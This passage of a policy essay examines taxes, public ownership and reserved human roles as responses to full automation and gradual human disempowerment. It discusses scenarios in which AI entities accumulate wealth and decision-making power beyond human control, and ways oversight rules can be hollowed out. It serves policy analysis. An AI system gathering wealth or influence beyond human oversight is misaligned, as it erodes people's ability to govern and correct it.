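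In the land auction, where people needed a tenth of the land to stay alive, a levy of 0.5% would be enough, but it would have to stay in place. If a parliament repealed the 1% levy after the human share had settled at 20%, the share would halve in about 16 years and fall to 1% in about 64.

The levy also has to reach all machine wealth. Suppose 1% of that wealth escapes a 2.5% annual levy. The untaxed part grows 2.5 percentage points a year faster than the rest and overtakes it after about 184 years, even if no owner moves wealth to avoid the levy. From then on, the levy covers a shrinking minority of machine wealth, and the human share again falls towards zero.

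People who spend the money instead of saving it also lose their share of wealth, but they keep an income that grows with the machines' holdings. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) study this case in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. In their model, an AI entity owns all capital, people live entirely on the tax it pays, and the government chooses the tax rate that makes people best off over time. Korinek and Lockwood compare this choice to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow.

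In the simplest version, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at about 4% a year. If people care more about keeping their consumption steady over time, and machine capital grows by 20% a year before tax, the best rate is about 11%. Either rate could make people very comfortable, but they would own nothing, and their whole income would depend on the AI entity continuing to pay.

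### Removing the advantage

Tax law creates part of the machines' advantage. Suppose a clerk earns $50,000, her employer pays a 10% payroll tax, and software that does the same work costs $52,000. The clerk is cheaper before tax, but she costs $55,000 with it, so the employer saves $3,000 by replacing her. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists several ways to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, including lower payroll taxes, an end to tax deductions for automation, and a levy on firms that automate and lay people off.

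Some tax systems go further and subsidise machines. According to Korinek and Lockwood, a firm that borrows to buy equipment can sometimes deduct both the interest and more than the equipment's actual depreciation. The effective tax rate on that investment can then fall below zero.

One objection to robot taxes is that robots are hard to define. A warehouse arm probably counts, but it is less clear whether a spreadsheet does, even though spreadsheets also replaced clerks. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites scholars who think robot taxes may be difficult to define, administer and justify. Korinek and Lockwood add that taxing machines used in production discourages useful investment, at least while people remain the main consumers.

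Cutting payroll tax avoids both problems, because a government can do it without defining a robot. The government would have to replace the revenue, which Korinek and Lockwood would do mainly by taxing consumption. But a tax on AI itself could make sense later. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, find that it becomes worthwhile once AI is good enough that office workers start to consider manual jobs.

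Equal regulation is harder to achieve than equal taxation. A government could pay for couriers' sick leave out of general taxes, so that the robot firm from the first example shared the cost. But a delivery robot doesn't need a minimum wage or rest breaks, and abolishing these rules would protect couriers' jobs only by worsening their pay and conditions.

Even a perfectly neutral tax removes only the advantage that the law creates. If the software's price falls to $20,000, the clerk loses her job under any neutral tax.

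A more ambitious proposal is to change which machines people invent. Korinek and Lockwood describe an argument by Korinek and Stiglitz that a tax on robots would encourage firms to develop tools that make workers more productive instead. Trammell and Patel think it is hopeless to try to keep labour necessary forever this way, because if wages kept rising with the economy, the profit from replacing workers would rise too, until somebody built machines to replace them. Their objection is convincing for the long run, but a delay of twenty years would still matter to people working now.

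Governments could also reserve some roles for people, even where machines are cheaper. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions and subsidising human participation in important sectors. They also warn that the more a rule costs companies, the harder they will try to get around it. A judge could satisfy an oversight rule by signing whatever the software drafts, without deciding anything. A country that insists on human officials may also fall behind countries that don't.

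The second problem is worse for some roles than for others. A country could probably keep slow human judges without losing much to its rivals, because its citizens can't take their cases to a quicker foreign court. Keeping human soldiers could be a much greater disadvantage if a neighbour had automated its army. Yet soldiers and police officers are the people whose power to refuse orders matters most in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Reserved roles would protect people's influence better than their income, since there could hardly be enough such roles to employ everyone.

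### Returning wealth to people

Irwin and colleagues favour a tax on AI use. AI companies commonly charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. A token tax would add a percentage to the customer's bill, for example 10 cents on $1 of tokens. The government of the customer's country would collect it, which would give poorer countries some revenue from AI systems that foreign companies own.

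The cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens, to stop AI companies from under-reporting them. If it couldn't verify the number, it would charge a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model had generated its answers.

A company could avoid the tax by running a freely available model on its own computers, because it would receive no bill. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips, along with hardware that reports how its owner uses it, but they present this as a research problem rather than a working system. Powerful countries might also retaliate, as the United States did when it threatened tariffs against countries that taxed American digital services. Irwin and colleagues reply that a bloc such as the European Union would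 be harder to intimidate than a single country.

A more basic problem is that these tax proposals exempt business use to avoid discouraging investment. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes would pay the tax, while an insurer that replaced its claims assessors with the same model would not. The tax is therefore a reasonable way to raise money but a poor way to protect the assessors or slow the growth of machine-run firms.

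Irwin and colleagues propose a tax set as a percentage of the bill for tokens. They prefer this to a tax on computation partly because a more efficient model may need half the computation to write the same number of tokens, which would halve the revenue from a computation tax. But their own tax would also raise half as much if competition halved the price of tokens, because it is not a fixed charge per token.

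The tax might also raise less and less money. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that AI software will eventually become so plentiful that it earns almost none of the economy's income. After full automation, the income would go to the owners of scarce hardware, such as chips and robots. Irwin and colleagues could accept this prediction, because they limit their proposal to the period when people are still the main consumers.

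Trammell and Patel propose taxing capital directly and worldwide, at higher rates for larger fortunes. They expect the largest fortunes to grow fastest. The levy formula applies to rich and poor people as well as to machines and people. A flat consumption tax with the revenue shared equally would be less wasteful, but they argue that it would still let ownership become completely concentrated.

Their tax would slow growth by discouraging saving. The effect would be larger than that of a capital tax today, because under full automation saving drives growth by itself. They accept the slower growth. They worry more that owners will move their capital to countries with lower taxes, which they expect automation to make easier.

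Most owners can shift capital away from a tax by building their next factory abroad, without moving the ones they already have. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one raises its tax, so she puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade before she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes less than a year. Robot factories also wouldn't need skilled local workers, so they could operate almost anywhere, including international waters and eventually space.

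Countries have forced tax havens to cooperate before. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America if they hid American customers' accounts, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But Switzerland was much smaller than the United States, and Trammell and Patel fear that a future haven could attract so much capital that it outgrew everyone who might punish it. They suggest that AI may be unusually good at detecting cheating and making threats credible, but call this a "tenuous hope".

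Two other taxes would avoid part of the problem. One is a tax on land, which owners can't move. But land and other natural resources earn only about 5% of income, so Trammell and Patel doubt that taxing them could limit inequality unless they became much scarcer. That small share would matter less in the land auction, where the rising rents that threaten people would also increase the tax's revenue. The other is a tax on large inheritances, though it would raise nothing from a machine that never died. Trammell and Patel favour it because it does less to discourage saving, since roughly half of what people leave is money they would have spent had they lived longer.

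### Guaranteeing a floor

A basic income, a regular payment to everyone, can guarantee a minimum standard of living only if it keeps up with the cost of what people need to buy. If the economy grows by 10% a year, a fixed payment halves relative to average income about every seven years. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* therefore recommends tying the payment to income from capital.

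An alternative is universal basic capital, which would give everyone a share of the machines instead of a share of the tax revenue. Payments would grow automatically with profits. Recipients could not sell their shares, because many would otherwise sell them and end up with nothing. A government could collect the shares through an equity tax, which companies pay in stock instead of cash. Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership as insurance against uncertainty, because it pays most if AI takes over most of the economy.

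Several politicians and executives proposed funds of this kind in 2026. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that six large AI companies each give the American government a 5% stake, together worth about $800 billion, according to *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita* (Hill and Menke). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted 50% of the major AI companies, a stake worth $7 trillion according to *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026).

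Altman's stake would be worth about $2,400 per American and, at a 4% return, would pay each person less than $100 a year. Sanders's would pay about $820. Neither would replace a wage unless the companies grew enormously, which is also when people would most need the money.

Hill and Menke object that Altman's fund would eventually run out because it would sell its shares. Selling a tenth of them each year might raise $1.4 trillion over a decade. In the derivation, the fund would therefore act as a temporary levy. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, whose returns now contribute more to the national budget than oil does.

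Countries without leading AI companies have fewer shares to collect. Progress' *We squandered the North Sea oil windfall* proposes that Britain charge properly for scarce grid connections and keep a royalty or stake when public data or research creates commercial value.

The companies' motives also deserve suspicion. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want public investment as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever it restricted that company. If citizens held the shares in their own names, ministers would have less control over the money, but voters might still dislike rules that reduced their dividends.

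Kulveit and colleagues warn that all such transfers also leave people dependent on the state. This dependence is somewhat less dangerous when people own shares individually than when they receive a yearly grant, because taking away shares is more conspicuous than failing to raise a benefit. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* argues that a tax-funded basic income would give owners a strong incentive to hide their capital and lobby for smaller payments.

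Public ownership also cannot help with wealth that machines own themselves. If that wealth grew faster than human capital, people's combined share could vanish even if they divided their own holdings equally. Preventing that would require taxing the machines or banning them from owning property.

### What the optimists could accept

People who expect humans to prosper as owners have little reason to oppose a levy on machine wealth. Tom Davidson already suggests taxing any wages that machines earn. *Life after work* relies on governments sharing the income from automation, so it offers little basis for objecting in principle to capital taxes or public ownership. The company behind it would presumably reject reserved roles and any tax meant to slow automation, since it is trying to achieve full automation.

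Optimists about human work should find equal tax treatment easy to accept, because if people are worth hiring, removing a tax penalty on hiring them can only help. Broad ownership also supports Tabarrok's argument that people will spend the machines' profits on one another's services, because it gives most people some profits to spend.

Optimists about human labour have less reason to accept a permanent levy. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* finds that if some essential tasks always require people, AI's share of income rises for a while and then shrinks, and inequality falls back towards its earlier level. A government could answer this objection by passing a levy that would start only if labour's share of income fell below, say, 40%. If the optimists were right, nobody would pay it. Irwin and colleagues would want such a law soon, before governments stop needing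 their citizens' taxes.

### Kulveit and colleagues' remedies

Taxes and dividends deal mainly with money, while Kulveit and colleagues are also concerned with who makes decisions. They divide possible remedies into four groups, beginning with measurement. Statisticians could record AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. They could also record how much AI systems spend without supervision and how many major company decisions they make. Researchers could track how much popular culture people still create and whether laws are becoming too complicated for people to understand.

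The second group of proposals would limit AI's influence through required human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue, restrictions on AI ownership, and social norms against handing over too much to AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect these measures to be mostly "stopgaps", because the economies that rejected them, where people had the least say, might become the most powerful.

The third group of proposals would strengthen people's own influence. One idea is an AI delegate that argues for a citizen's views at machine speed. It could, for example, object to part of a thousand-page budget that she could never read herself. This would work only if the delegate were loyal to her, which requires the kind of alignment that Davidson hopes for. Kulveit and colleagues also want faster and more representative democratic procedures, better forecasting, and AI systems whose work people can understand.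 But they doubt that giving voters more direct power would be enough, because whoever shaped the culture could then influence how people voted.

The last group of proposals is for research into how a whole society of people and machines could stay aligned with human interests, which the paper calls "ecosystem alignment". This research would draw on ecology and economics as well as computer science. It is the paper's least developed remedy, since by the paper's own account nobody yet has a convincing picture of what success would look like.

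Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment", and the sentence was still on the paper's website in October 2026. A levy of 1%, for example, would be enough to preserve a fifth of all wealth for people, but no one has explained how to make a government keep collecting it for centuries from machines that hold the other four fifths.
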